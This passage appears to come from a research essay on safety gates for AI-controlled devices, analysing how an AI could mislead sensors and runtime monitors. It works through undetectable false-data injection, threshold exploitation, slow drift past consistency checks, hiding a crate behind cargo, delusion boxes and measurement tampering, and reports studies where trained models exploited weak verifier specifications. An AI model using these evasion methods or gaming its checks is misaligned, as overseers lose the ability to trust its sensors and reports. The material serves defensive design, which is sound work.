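The experiments support the theorem. In 21,000 trials with true observations, the rover took no hazardous action, which Huang and colleagues define as an irreversible action with at least one false precondition. In the most extreme trials, they corrupted every plan that contained an irreversible action or made every inventory entry false. Under a comparison rule that allows any action unless the software has established that a precondition is false, the rover took a hazardous action in about 7% of trials.

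The researchers also ran a more detailed simulation with the AI model in charge. Over 58 runs, the model proposed 19 irreversible actions with an unconfirmed precondition during normal work, and the researchers inserted four more. The software withheld all 23. Under the comparison rule, the rover carried out all 21 such proposals, and eight were hazardous. In six of those eight cases, the rover delivered cargo to a stand that was already occupied, and the cargo ended up on the ground.

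Huang and colleagues then weakened the assumption that readings are true by reversing each observation with a fixed probability. They found no hazardous actions in 5,000 trials with error rates from 0.001 to 0.02. A hazardous action occurred in 2 of 1,000 trials at a rate of 0.05 and in 4 of 1,000 at a rate of 0.1. In the detailed simulation, 40 of 5,537 observations were wrong, a rate of 0.0072, which is within the range that produced no hazardous actions.

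This is good evidence that the design tolerates random error. A false reading causes harm only if it confirms a precondition of an irreversible action, and most random errors don't. An AI that could choose its errors would choose ones that confirm such a precondition. The trials didn't include such an AI. The errors were random and independent, the planner was a program that looked for the shortest plan, and the researchers had switched off its deliberate faults for this test.

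The error rate also varies by source, which the average doesn't show. Readings of serial plates were wrong 0.57% of the time, while readings of an item in the rover's gripper were wrong 4.69% of the time (3 of 64). A planner that could choose between sources could increase its own error rate by choosing the less accurate one, without tampering with a sensor.

The planner might also benefit from repeating readings. The published algorithm lets it request a reading again, and the new value replaces the old one. A serial-plate reading takes 5.7 seconds, so 60 would take less than six minutes. If their errors were independent, the chance of at least one wrong value would be about 29%. Not every wrong value would be useful to the planner, and readings from the same position might share the same error, so the real risk could be much lower. Random trials with an honest planner can't measure that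 risk.

### Bounds that hold for every policy

The probabilistic reply succeeds if ε is an upper limit for every policy the AI could follow, because the limit then covers even the worst one.

*Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues, 2025) proves a bound of this kind for robots that perceive their state perfectly. A filter, called a shield, permits an action only if the robot can then continue in a way that keeps its risk of reaching an unsafe state within a fixed number of steps at or below λ. If the robot starts in a safe state and always has a permitted action, its risk over n steps is at most 1 − (1 − λ)ⁿ. The formula resembles the one in the footnote, but the proof covers every policy for choosing among permitted actions, including the worst.

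Imperfect perception makes it harder to tell which actions are acceptable. Scarbro and colleagues' main example is a robot on a simulated taxiway that estimates its position from camera images. They replace each estimate with a set of positions that should include the true one with a chosen probability, such as 99%. A shield then permits an action only if it is acceptable for every position in the set. They calculate the sets from sample images, so the 99% applies only if the images in operation come from the same distribution. The images may no longer match that distribution once the shield is running, because it changes where the robot goes and therefore what its camera records. Scarbro and colleagues leave a guarantee that accounts for this change to future work.

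Dixit, Mei and colleagues (2024) solve part of this problem in *Perceive With Confidence*. Their robot walks through rooms that contain chairs, and a vision system draws a box around each chair. For each of about 400 sample rooms, they calculated how much larger the boxes had to be to cover the chairs completely from every position. They then chose an enlargement that was sufficient for most rooms. In a new room of the same kind, the enlarged boxes have a chosen probability of covering the chairs from every position, so the robot's choice of route can't lower that probability.

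The worst-case method was compared with one that averages errors over positions. In simulation, the averaging method exceeded its permitted error rate at every level tested. In 30 real room layouts with a target of 85% safety, the worst-case method enlarged the boxes by 0.73 m and was safe in 90% of trials. The averaging method enlarged them by only 0.02 m, mistook occupied space for free space in every trial, and led to a collision in half of them. Part of the difference arises because each trial includes many views and therefore many chances of error. The rest arises because even an ordinary planner can invalidate an average error rate just by choosing where to go.

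Their guarantee holds only if the chairs stay still and the new room comes from the same distribution as the samples, and in practice the researchers checked only a selection of positions. It would not cover an AI that could move chairs, change the lighting or choose its room. If 15% of rooms defeat the vision system, there is about a 96% chance that at least one of 20 randomly drawn rooms will defeat it.

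Engineers of a proof-gated device can average over things that the AI can neither influence nor predict, such as electronic noise in the sensor. They have to assume the worst case for everything else, including the cart's position, the lamps and the number of attempts. The framework of Dalrymple and colleagues allows for this by using sets of probability distributions, but engineers still have to show that each set is large enough.

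Testing alone can show this only in simple cases. To establish with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 0.001 in one arrangement of the room, engineers need about 3,000 readings without an error. If the AI controls ten lamps that can each be on or off, there are 1,024 arrangements. To have the same confidence about all of them at once, engineers need about 10,000 readings without an error in each, or roughly ten million in total. At ten readings a second, that takes 12 days. With 30 lamps, it would take about 80,000 years.

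A physical argument can replace most of these tests. If engineers can show that the sensor's errors always increase as the room gets darker, they need to test it only with every lamp off. That one test could justify a margin, such as the cart's 1.8 m threshold, for every lighting plan the AI could devise.

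## When redundant sensors and monitors fail to notice

Designers can try to catch sensor errors as they happen instead of limiting every error in advance. They could give the cart several distance sensors and the kind of runtime monitor that Ammann recommends. An AI may be able to falsify one reading, but it would then have to falsify all the others to match.

A monitor can detect only disagreement between sensors, so this defence works well when the AI can influence some of them but not the rest, and badly when a single change misleads all of them in the same way.

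### How a residual check works

Most monitors of this kind calculate a residual, which is the difference between the readings received and those that the state estimate predicts. Suppose the cart has three forward-facing distance sensors, each with random noise of about 0.1 m (one standard deviation). The check has four steps:

1. Collect the three readings.
2. Find the distance that fits them best. For three equally accurate sensors, this is the average.
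3. Subtract the average from each reading. The three differences are the residual.
4. Square the differences, add them up and take the square root. If the result exceeds a threshold, raise the alarm.

Noise alone produces some residual, so a low threshold causes false alarms. If the noise is normally distributed, a threshold of 0.3 m produces a false alarm about once in 90 checks, or every nine seconds at ten checks a second. Raising the threshold to 0.5 m reduces this to about once in 270,000 checks, or every seven and a half hours.

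In each row of this table, the true distance to the crate is 0.8 m and the threshold is 0.5 m:

| Readings (m) | Average | Median | Size of residual | Alarm? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75, 0.80, 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.07 | No |
| 0.80, 0.80, 1.60 | 1.07 | 0.80 | 0.65 | Yes |
| 0.80, 1.60, 1.60 | 1.33 | 1.60 | 0.65 | Yes |
| 1.55, 1.60, 1.65 | 1.60 | 1.60 | 0.07 | No |

The alarm goes off whether one or two of the three readings are false, but the median is correct only when one is. The residual is the same size in both cases, so it shows that something is wrong but not which sensors are right. When all three readings are 0.8 m too high, the residual is the same as it was with accurate readings, so no alarm goes off. The gate accepts a distance of 1.6 m and the cart hits the crate.

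### Errors that leave no residual

*False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids* (Liu, Ning and Reiter, 2011) proved a general version of this result. Control centres estimate the state of a power grid from meter readings and use residual checks to find bad data. Engineers had designed some of these checks to handle several related errors at once, so those checks seemed likely to catch deliberate falsification too.

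The standard model is z = Hx + e. Here x is the list of unknown quantities, z is the list of readings, e is the noise, and H is a matrix that converts a state into the readings it should produce. For the cart, x is a single distance and H is a column of three ones. The best estimate is

x̂ = (HᵀWH)⁻¹HᵀWz

where W gives more weight to more accurate meters. If K stands for everything in front of z, then x̂ = Kz. Multiplying K by H gives the identity matrix, which means that the method returns exactly x when the readings are exactly Hx.

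Now suppose an attacker picks any false change in the state, c, and adds a = Hc to the readings. The new estimate is

K(z + Hc) = Kz + KHc = x̂ + c

and the new residual is

(z + Hc) − H(x̂ + c) = z − Hx̂.

The estimate moves by c, but the residual stays the same however large c is. In the last row of the table, c is 0.8 m and a is 0.8 m on each sensor. The attack succeeds because the false readings match what another possible state would have produced.

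The theorem assumes that the model is linear and that the attacker knows H and has access to every meter whose reading has to change. Liu, Ning and Reiter think these requirements are hard to meet in a power grid, because its configuration changes often, power companies guard the details, and many of the meters are in protected buildings. Knowing H would be easy for the cart's AI, because the relation between distance and reading is so simple. Getting access would be harder, as it is with any channel manipulation.

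If a system uses m meters to estimate n unknown quantities, an attacker who controls more than m − n of the meters can always find a change that leaves no residual. For the cart, m − n is 2, so the AI needs all three sensors. In a large system, far fewer may be enough. In a simulated grid with 1,122 meters, Liu, Ning and Reiter usually needed to alter only ten to give one chosen quantity a chosen false value, because each quantity affects only a few meters. Likewise, if a robot has 20 sensors and only three face the crate, the other 17 provide no protection against an error about the crate.

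The theorem also suggests a defence, which is to keep one of the cart's three sensors out of the AI's reach. That sensor's entry in a must then be zero. An attack goes undetected only if every entry equals c, so c must be zero too, and any false change leaves a residual.

The AI could still exploit the monitor's threshold. Suppose the true distance is 1.1 m and the AI adds 0.61 m to the readings from the two sensors it controls. The average rises to about 1.51 m, the residual stays just under 0.5 m, and the gate lets the cart continue. The cart then hits the obstacle at about 0.6 m/s. Liu, Ning and Reiter call this kind of attack generalized false data injection. To prevent such collisions, designers have to increase the gate's margin by whatever error the monitor's threshold lets through.

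### Outvoting false sensors

When only one of the cart's three sensors is wrong, the median still gives the right distance. Fawzi, Tabuada and Diggavi (2012), in *Secure estimation and control for cyber-physical systems under adversarial attacks*, found the general condition for this kind of recovery. In their model, the state changes according to x(t+1) = Ax(t), and the sensors report y(t) = Cx(t) + e(t). The error e(t) is zero for honest sensors and can be anything for corrupted ones. It is possible to recover the state despite any q corrupted sensors if and only if, for every nonzero z,

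|supp(Cz) ∪ supp(CAz) ∪ … ∪ supp(CAᵀ⁻¹z)| > 2q

where T is the number of time steps observed (the last exponent is T − 1) and supp means the set of sensors with a nonzero entry. In other words, any difference between two possible states must show up in more than 2q sensors during the period of observation.

Shoukry and Tabuada (2013), in *Event-Triggered State Observers for Sparse Sensor Noise/Attacks*, express the condition in terms of observability. A system is observable when its readings over time are enough to work out its state. If up to s sensors may be corrupted, the readings determine the state uniquely if and only if the system remains observable no matter which 2s sensors are removed.

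To see why the number is 2s instead of s, suppose two sensors read 0.8 m and two others read 1.6 m. If up to two may be corrupted, either pair could be correct, and the readings can't show which. With three sensors and at most one corrupted, removing any two leaves one, which is enough to measure a distance. Both papers conclude that recovery is impossible once half or more of the sensors are corrupted. Fawzi and colleagues also prove that almost all linear systems can tolerate any number below half, such as one out of three or two out of five.

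These theorems allow false readings of any size, but they assume that the system is linear with known equations, that the sensors not under attack have no noise, and that the set of attacked sensors doesn't change. *A Satisfiability Modulo Theory Approach to Secure State Reconstruction* (2015) extends the definition to nonlinear systems.

However, a gate doesn't always need to recover the true state. The cart's gate only needs to avoid overestimating the distance. If it acts on the shortest of the three readings, one uncompromised sensor that can detect the crate is enough to stop the cart, even if the AI controls the other two. The limit of one half therefore matters less for safety than it first appears. The drawback is that the cart will also stop whenever any sensor reads too short.

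### Consistency over time

A monitor can also compare each reading with earlier ones. If the cart is 1.0 m from the crate and drives 0.2 m towards it, the next reading should be 0.8 m. A reading of 1.6 m would be suspicious even if all three sensors gave it.

Pasqualetti, Dörfler and Bullo (2012), in *Attack Detection and Identification in Cyber-Physical Systems*, worked out what such a monitor can detect. They distinguish static monitors, which look at each set of readings separately, from dynamic monitors, which know the system's equations and use the whole history. An attack u is undetectable by a dynamic monitor if there are two starting states, x₁ and x₂, for which

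y(x₁, u, t) = y(x₂, 0, t) at every time t.

The left side is the readings during the attack, and the right side is the readings of an undisturbed system that may have started in a different state.

On the cart, an AI that starts adding 0.8 m to the readings partway through the approach fails this test, because the reading jumps. But an AI that has added 0.8 m since the first reading passes, because the readings fall by 0.2 m at each step, exactly as they would if the cart had started 0.8 m farther from the crate.

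For a linear system with ẋ = Ax + Bu and y = Cx + Du, Pasqualetti and colleagues prove that an undetectable attack exists if and only if some number s, nonzero state x and attack g satisfy

(sI − A)x − Bg = 0 and Cx + Dg = 0.

The first equation requires the hidden change in the state to develop as the system's laws allow. The second requires the attack to cancel that change's effect on the readings. A constant false distance on the cart satisfies both with s = 0.

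The theorem assumes an attacker who knows the equations and the complete state at all times and has unlimited computing power. It also leaves out noise, which would help the attacker because, as Pasqualetti and colleagues point out, an attack can stay hidden by resembling ordinary noise. If the monitor knows the cart's speed only to within 5%, which is 0.1 m/s at 2 m/s, the AI could increase the false distance by 0.1 m every second without a detectable conflict with the wheel readings. The false distance would reach 0.8 m after eight seconds, during which the cart would travel 16 m. The researchers who misled the yacht's navigation system also did so gradually.

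So dynamic monitoring mainly limits when and how quickly an AI can introduce an error. This is useful, especially for a device that makes short journeys and starts each one from a position people have checked.

### Test movements

A monitor can also send the device an unexpected test signal and check that the readings change as they should. Pasqualetti and colleagues prove that this doesn't help against the worst attacks on a linear system. The test signal only adds its own response to the readings, and the attack still cancels everything that would have revealed it.

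Real machines are not perfectly linear, and Andersson and Dán (2026) use this to detect sensor attacks in *Active Bayesian Inference for Robust Control under Sensor False Data Injection Attacks*. They simulated a cart that balances a pole and has a wheel encoder, a camera and an inertial sensor. The monitor estimates the probability that each sensor is under attack. When it is unsure about one, it chooses a movement that should produce clearly different readings depending on whether that sensor is compromised. It then ignores any sensor it judges to be compromised. This method controlled the cart much better than the others they tested, in attacks on one or several sensors, especially during long attacks.

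A similar test would work for distance sensors. Suppose the crate's wide, flat front is 0.8 m away. If the cart turns by 45 degrees, the sensor's beam meets the front at an angle and should measure 0.8/cos 45°, or 1.13 m. A surface 1.6 m away would give 2.26 m. An AI that always adds 0.8 m would report 1.93 m, which matches neither. To escape detection, it would have to calculate a suitable false reading for every angle.

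With each extra test, the AI therefore needs more exact knowledge and better access, although an AI with complete control of the data could still pass. Andersson and Dán assume that the attacker cannot alter the motor commands, but in proof-gated action the AI proposes those commands. The monitor would so have to choose the test movements itself and keep them secret until the cart made them.

### Watermarks against replayed readings

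Secret test signals are most useful against replay, in which an attacker records normal readings and plays them back later. *Secure Control Against Replay Attacks* compares this to intruders who replay old security video while they break in. Replay suits an attacker who doesn't know how the system works but expects it to run steadily. The recorded readings are genuine, so they have the right statistical properties. In some systems, the residual check eventually raises alarms no more often during a replay than in normal operation. In others, the residual grows until the check detects the replay without a secret test signal.

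For the first group, Yilin Mo and Bruno Sinopoli proposed a remedy later called physical watermarking. Liu, Mo and Johansson explain in *Active Detection against Replay Attack* that the controller adds a small random amount to each command. Genuine readings show the effects of the latest random amounts, whereas a recording shows the effects of old ones, so replaying one tends to increase the residual. The random amounts also make control less precise. Doubling their variance doubles both the loss of performance and the expected rise in the squared residual, so designers have to decide how much performance to give up for better detection.

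The cart's controller could watermark the sensor readings by varying the cart's speed slightly at random. This would defend well against a recording like the 21-second loop at Natanz, as long as the attacker couldn't see the variations in time to copy them. But it would not expose an AI that adds 0.8 m to live readings, because those readings still contain the watermark. Liu, Mo and Johansson also report that later researchers defined a stronger class of adversary whose attacks the original watermarking scheme fails to detect.

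### Recent tests on robots and vehicles

*Safety in Embodied AI* (2026), a survey, lists many methods for detecting attacks on ultrasonic sensors, radar, satellite navigation and inertial sensors. These methods check for unusual features in a signal or for disagreement between sensors. Published results are often good when the attacker can falsify one kind of sensor and the monitor can compare it with another kind that the attacker cannot reach.

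*D-SLAMSpoof* (Nagata, Koide et al., 2026) studies vehicles that find their position with lidar. The attacker has one laser device beside the road and knows the route and the type of lidar, but has no access to the vehicle's software or data. The defence compares the direction and speed calculated from lidar with those from inertial sensors, which measure the vehicle's own motion. A laser cannot affect inertial sensors, so a large difference suggests an attack. The method detected the resulting position errors with more than 90% accuracy. The vehicle then navigated by its inertial sensors until the attack ended.

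This is strong evidence that such a monitor can protect a vehicle's estimate of its own position. It would not help the cart detect the hidden crate, because inertial sensors measure how the cart moves, not what is in front of it.

*Development of Vision-Language Model-based GNSS Spoofing Detection for Autonomous Vehicle Navigation* (2026) describes a similar comparison for satellite navigation. An AI model examined front-camera images and measurements of speed, acceleration and turning, and the system checked the result against the reported position. Two versions of the model each detected all 20 attacks that made a stationary vehicle appear to be moving. Of 60 overshoot attacks, one version detected 56 and the other 53. A method that misses 14% of attacks would still have about a 5% chance of detecting 20 in a row, so even the perfect score leaves some doubt. The attacks falsified only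 the satellite signal, not the camera or motion sensor data.

*Cross-Modal Phantom* (2026) removed that limitation by falsifying camera and lidar data together, so that both showed an object that didn't exist. In simulation, a standard object detector accepted 342 of 400 false objects, including 176 of 200 vehicles. This attack is less dangerous to a gate than one that hides objects, because a cautious cart would stop for an extra object. Still, it is evidence that different kinds of sensors can be made to agree on something false.

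Redundancy can also fail because a system combines its sensors badly. *SoK* (2025), a review of attacks on autonomous vehicles, traces how attacks on lidar can lead to collisions when lidar dominates the combined estimate. Suppose the cart has a lidar with noise of 0.02 m and two other sensors with noise of 0.1 m. The usual weighting gives the lidar about 93% of the influence. If it reads 1.6 m while the others correctly read 0.8 m, the combined estimate is 1.54 m, and the gate lets the cart continue. Without a residual check, the two extra sensors provide almost no protection. Such a check would easily catch the error, because both sensors disagree with the estimate by more than seven times their normal noise.

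### One crate in front of every sensor

In all of these attacks, somebody alters data or sends false signals, but neither happens in the case of the cart with the load on its front. The load hides the low crate from all three sensors, and each correctly measures the distance to the wall 0.8 m behind the crate.

The theorem about 2s sensors doesn't help in this case, whichever distance we define as the state. If the state is the distance to the crate, all three sensors give the wrong value, so all three count as corrupted and the theorem guarantees nothing. If the state is the distance to the nearest visible surface, none of the sensors is corrupted. The theorem then guarantees that the system can recover that distance exactly, but the cart needs the distance to the crate.

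The other checks also fail to detect the manipulation. The three readings agree, so the residual is no larger than ordinary noise. They fall by 0.2 m at each step because the cart really is approaching a wall. If the controller varies the speed at random, the distance to the wall varies with it, so the watermark appears in the readings. The inertial sensors confirm the motion, and the light reaching the sensors is genuine.

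A monitor that stores past readings might still detect the change. If the sensors could see the crate before the AI stacked the load, the reading would jump from the crate to the wall while the cart stood still. To avoid this, the AI would have to load the cart somewhere else and then approach the crate, as a cart delivering goods would normally do.

A more sophisticated monitor that predicts what will happen next may fail in the same way. In their survey of robots that use world models, Liu and colleagues note that such predictions can start from false sensor data. If the monitor starts from a state without the crate, it will reason correctly from that state and predict a safe drive towards the wall.

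A common cause, in engineering, is an event that makes several components fail together. It can make redundancy much less valuable even when no AI is involved. Suppose each of two sensors fails once in 1,000 readings. If the failures are independent, both sensors fail together once in a million readings, which is about every 28 hours at ten readings a second. Now suppose that one reading in 10,000 comes from a place where glare blinds both sensors, and that each sensor's failure rate already includes these readings. Both then fail together about once in 10,000 readings, or every 17 minutes, which is about a hundred times as often, even though each sensor is as reliable as before.

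An AI could make both sensors fail on every reading by choosing to stay in the glare, just as it can defeat a single sensor by staying in dim light.

Andersson and Dán assume this kind of independence to simplify their calculations. They justify it by saying that a powerful attacker could target any sensor. But if each of three sensors has a 1% chance of being under attack, independence implies that all three are under attack only one time in a million. An AI that gains nothing unless it misleads all three has reason to mislead either all of them or none.

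### Sensors that the same plan cannot fool

To judge whether redundant sensors protect against an AI, designers need to compare the permitted plans that would fool each sensor, meaning those that make it overestimate the distance by more than the margin. If the gate acts on the shorter of two readings, a plan works only if it fools both sensors. The pair is therefore secure when no permitted plan does so, even if each sensor is easy to fool by itself. If every plan that fools one also fools the other, the second sensor adds nothing against manipulation.

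Two identical sensors mounted side by side may have independent electronic faults, so both may fail at random only once in a million readings. But almost any object that blocks one will block the other.

Sensors that use different physical principles or viewpoints are fooled by different conditions. Radar can pass through cardboard, so a cardboard load that hides a metal crate from a laser may not hide it from radar. Darkness affects a camera but not a lidar, which supplies its own light. A ceiling camera would see the crate from above, so the AI would have to hide the crate from two directions at once to fool both that camera and the front sensors.

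These sensors can still share other weaknesses. If their readings travel over the same network, the AI may be able to delay them all. If the same software combines them, a change to that software can falsify them all. A ceiling camera and a lidar may also depend on the same map of the room. Designers therefore have to examine the sensors and everything else between the scene and the gate.

No monitor can prove that F₁ and F₂ have no plan in common, because that depends on everything the AI can do in the room. But assuming they have none is much narrower than assuming that one sensor is always right, and engineers can often support it with a physical argument. For example, if the AI can only drive the cart and stack loads on it, they need to show that no load the AI can lift would block the ceiling camera's view of the floor ahead.

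## Whether AI systems would manipulate what a checker sees

Cargo can hide a crate from every sensor on the cart, but the AI still has to put the cargo in the right place. Premise 4 assumes that the AI would look for plans like this and be able to find them. That depends on opportunity, ability and motive. Premise 3 covers opportunity, which comes from the device and from what the AI is allowed to do. Motive means only that the AI's objective or training makes manipulation advantageous, whether or not the AI feels anything about the gate.

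Current AI would have little trouble writing the certificates. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code*, gave models a formal specification and asked for a program with a machine-checked proof that the program meets it. On one set of test problems, Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded 97.6% of the time. Finding a physical arrangement that misleads a sensor is a different skill, and there is much less evidence about it.

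### The delusion box

In an early formal account of the motive, *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), Ring and Orseau imagine an agent that observes the world through a device it can program, the "delusion box". At each step, the agent chooses both an action and a rule the box uses to convert the real observation into the one the agent receives. The box initially passes observations on unchanged, and Ring and Orseau ask which kinds of agent would change the rule.

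An agent that maximises a reward between 0 and 1 would do so if the reward is part of what it observes, because it can set the box to show a reward of 1 forever. The agent may not be sure that the box exists. Let P be the probability that it does, and let r be the average reward the agent expects if the box exists but it doesn't use it. Using the box is worth at least P. Not using it is worth at most Pr + (1 − P), even if a world without a box would always pay the full reward. Using the box is therefore the better choice once

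P > 1/(2 − r).

An agent that expects 0.5 from honest work will use the box once it is more than 67% sure that the box exists, if not sooner. For an agent that expects 0.9, the figure is 91%.

Ring and Orseau argue that two other agents would also use the box. One has a goal defined by its observations, so it can use the box to produce observations that meet the goal. The other tries to predict its observations, so it can use the box to make them monotonous and easier to predict. A fourth agent tries to learn as much as possible about the world, and it avoids constant use of the box because false observations would teach it nothing.

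These conclusions depend on several assumptions. The first three agents have goals that depend on what they observe, not on the world itself, and they lose nothing by using the box. The agents are also idealised planners that no computer could run. *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) points out that Ring and Orseau's arguments, although written formally, are not complete proofs.

An agent that feeds itself false observations may lose track of the world and so become less able to act. An AI behind a gate does not have this problem when it dims the lamps, because doing so misleads only the gate and the AI still has the obstacle's location.

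### Tampering with inputs

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) says that an agent can corrupt its reward by changing the program that computes it or by changing the information that the program receives. On the cart, the first would correspond to rewriting the gate's 1.5 m threshold, and the second to dimming the lamps. A well-protected gate rules out the first, so the argument from manipulation concerns only input tampering.

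An agent's situation can be drawn as a diagram in which arrows show what can affect what. Tampering can help the agent only if a chain of arrows runs from one of its actions, through the thing it tampers with, to its reward. A standard learning agent has such a chain, because an action can change how the camera relates to the scene, which changes the observation and then the reward. The chain shows that tampering might help the agent, but not that it would.

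In their example, an agent moves around a grid and earns a reward for each diamond it sees in a goal area. It sees four squares at a time. It can in effect tape a picture of a diamond to part of its camera lens by visiting a particular square. It earns the most by covering all four parts of its view with pictures and then going to the goal area.

If the agent and the reward program share a camera, tampering with it deprives the agent of information it needs. With separate cameras, the agent can tamper with the reward program's camera and keep its own view, so its overall incentive to tamper grows. The designers of a gate have good reasons to give it its own sensors, and doing so gives the AI less opportunity to interfere. But if the AI does find a way, it loses less by interfering than it would with shared sensors.

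Everitt and colleagues also describe objectives that remove the incentive. One rewards the agent according to its own beliefs about the world instead of its latest observation. Taping a picture to the lens doesn't make the agent believe it has found a diamond, so it gains nothing by doing so. This works only if the reward program interprets the agent's beliefs correctly and the observations sometimes reveal whether the agent has done the task. The agent must also have no incentive to corrupt its own model of the world, which designers can arrange by having it plan as if it will always use its present model.

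An AI whose objective concerns the true state of the world may still have an incentive to give a gate false sensor readings. Suppose its objective is to actually deliver goods, and the gate won't let its cart through a narrow aisle. A false reading wouldn't count as a delivery, but it would get the cart into the aisle. To remove that incentive, the objective has to include whatever the specification protects, which here means that the cart really doesn't hit anything. Even then, the AI might give the gate false readings whenever it was confident that the aisle was clear, and safety would depend on the AI's judgement instead of the gate's margin.

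### A diamond in a guarded vault

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes a system closer to a gate, because a judgement about camera images decides which plans go ahead. An AI protects a diamond in a vault full of machinery that people don't know how to operate. One part of the AI predicts what the camera will show after any sequence of actions. People rate some of these predicted videos, a model learns to imitate their ratings, and a search picks the actions whose predicted video the model rates highest.

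A plan that stops a thief, one that lets the thief escape and leaves a fake diamond, and one that tampers with the camera all lead to a video of a diamond on its pedestal. The system rates them all the same, so it doesn't favor the one that protects the diamond. The AI could choose one of the other two plans without intending to deceive anyone, just by ranking plans by what the camera will show and searching widely enough to include plans that people can't follow.

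Christiano and colleagues think it is sensible to install many independent sensors, but they don't want to rely on them because a sufficiently sophisticated plan might fool them all. They also consider it dangerous to need more and more sensors to protect the diamond from the AI that guards it.

They would prefer to ask the AI. To predict correctly what a camera will show after tampering, the AI must represent the tampering in some form. They therefore consider training an extra component, the reporter, to answer questions such as whether the diamond is really there. People can supply reliable answers only for simple cases. In those cases, a reporter that reveals what the AI has worked out gives the same answers as one that predicts what a person watching the video would believe. Training on these cases can't distinguish the two reporters, because their answers differ only when a plan fools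 the person.

A gate could treat a warning from an honest reporter as an additional reason to refuse. If the reporter mentioned a hidden crate, the cart would stop even though its sensors had missed the crate. But if the safety guarantee relied on the reporter, people would have to trust part of the AI, which proof-gated action is supposed to make unnecessary.

### When misleading the gate pays

A planning AI has a motive to manipulate a gate if it gains from getting through and manipulation is easier than compliance. The earlier crashes showed how a certificate could fail, but the AI gained nothing from them because a crashed cart can't make deliveries.

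Suppose instead that the crate is light enough to push aside. The specification forbids all contact, because the sensors can't distinguish a crate from a child. The AI scores 10 points for a delivery, minus one for every minute it takes. A detour takes 6 minutes and scores 4. Pushing past the crate takes 2 minutes, plus 1 minute to stack a load that hides the crate from the sensors, so it scores 7. If the trick fails, the AI has wasted a minute, takes the detour and scores 3. If the trick works with probability p, the AI's expected score is

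7p + 3(1 − p),

which exceeds 4 when p is above 25%.

Designers can change this calculation. If they deduct at least 3 points for every collision, the trick never beats the detour, however reliable the trick is. Shortening the detour to 3 minutes also works, because the detour then scores 7. To apply the penalty, designers need a record of collisions that the load can't distort, such as one from a bump sensor.

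A wider safety margin defeats more attempts at manipulation, but it also blocks more harmless routes, so the AI has more to gain from any manipulation that still works. This is a reason to give the cart good safe routes as well as a cautious gate.

Developers could also directly give an AI a motive to manipulate what the gate sees by rewarding it in training when the gate approves its proposals. An AI that receives the same reward whether or not the gate approves does not have this motive.

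### Reasons an AI might comply

An AI that considers only the immediate effect of each action would not take a minute to stack cargo to save time later, or dim a lamp now so that it could drive farther afterwards. Short-term planning therefore protects against manipulation that needs preparation, but not against tricks that benefit the AI immediately. Training can also weaken this protection. If developers reward completed deliveries, an AI that doesn't plan ahead may still acquire a habit of stacking cargo in front of the sensors, because that habit often preceded a high score.

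An objective tied to the true outcome is more promising. Luo and colleagues had found that a robot arm learned to open the wrong drawer when an AI model scored it from camera images. When they repeated the experiment with a different starting program, wrong-drawer failures rose by 3.8 percentage points under the image-based score, but fell by 1.6 points, within the margin of error, when the score came from the simulator's perfect record of the drawers. No real warehouse has such a record. Developers could use one to train an AI in simulation, but they would then have to show that it behaved the same way in a real building.

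### Tests for tampering

If designers can't be sure of an AI's motives, they could try to recognise manipulation when it happens. *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) presents four sets of text examples for testing this. One set represents the vault as short computer programs, in which a robber and a protector alter a list that contains a diamond. Three measurements check the hardness and shine of the list's contents and whether its printed description mentions a diamond. In one program, the robber takes the diamond but leaves an equally hard rock, and altered code falsifies the other two measurements.

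A detector has to distinguish these cases from those in which the diamond is really there. It is trained on some simple examples whose measurements are known to be right and many harder, unlabeled ones that may include tampering. Four methods beat simple baselines on the diamond programs. The best method was far from perfect on a second set, which consists of stories about an AI that must reach a profit target and may deceive its auditors instead. No method made much progress on a third set, which consists of computer functions that may pass their tests and still be wrong.

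The method that worked best on the stories learned from examples in which the measurements disagreed, because these may show what unsuccessful tampering looks like. So the sensor disagreements that a gate's monitor records could also help designers recognise later cases in which all the sensors agree but are wrong.

The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* takes up the same problem of how to tell whether a model predicts that a diamond will stay in the vault or only that the cameras will show one. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, tested detectors that look for unusual activity inside a model. Some worked well on particular tasks, but none worked across all models and tasks. Johnston and colleagues conclude that the technique may suit low-stakes uses but needs to improve before high-stakes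 use.

Roger and colleagues built the tampering into their examples, so their results concern detection and provide no evidence about whether an AI would tamper on its own. *DecepEval* (2026) addresses that question more directly by giving AI agents tasks in which they could manipulate an evaluation or misreport what they did, and examining when they do so.

### Models that exploit automatic checks

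In 2026, several studies found that AI systems exploit automatic checks, including formal verifiers. For *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, a thesis supervised by Tegmark, Tan (2026) trained models to write programs in Dafny, a language with a built-in verifier, and based the reward on the verifier's results. The average reward rose from 2.2% to 58.1% of the maximum, but some programs exploited weak specifications instead of doing what the task intended. Tan then removed the tasks with weak specifications and let the models revise their programs after feedback from the verifier. On the remaining tasks, training raised the pass rate from 9.7% to 31.1%.

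These programs passed because their specifications were bad, not because of false information about the world. But Tan's result shows that training against a verifier can lead a model to exploit whatever the verifier doesn't cover. If a gate has a good specification, the most obvious such gap is the sensing premise.

Ma and colleagues designed their training to prevent cheating. A model can pass a verifier without a real proof by weakening the specification, or by telling the verifier to assume what the model was supposed to prove. They added an audit that overrides the verifier, and chose scores that make both tricks unprofitable:

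| Submission | Score |
|---|---|
| Complete proof of the original specification | 2 to 3 |
| Honest partial proof | 0 to 1 |
| Proof of an altered specification | −1 to 0 |
| Proof that assumes its conclusion | −2 or less |

The scores work like the collision penalty on the cart. The audit can enforce them because both tricks leave evidence in the submitted text, whereas a load of cargo contains no such evidence.

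Ma and colleagues also had a model fix faults in real software while proving that a simplified version behaved correctly. When a second model that specialised in proofs helped, the share of attempts with a complete proof peaked at 88.1% during training, but at most 72.5% of the fixes passed the project's own tests. Such a gap can arise without cheating, because the proof covers only the simplified version.

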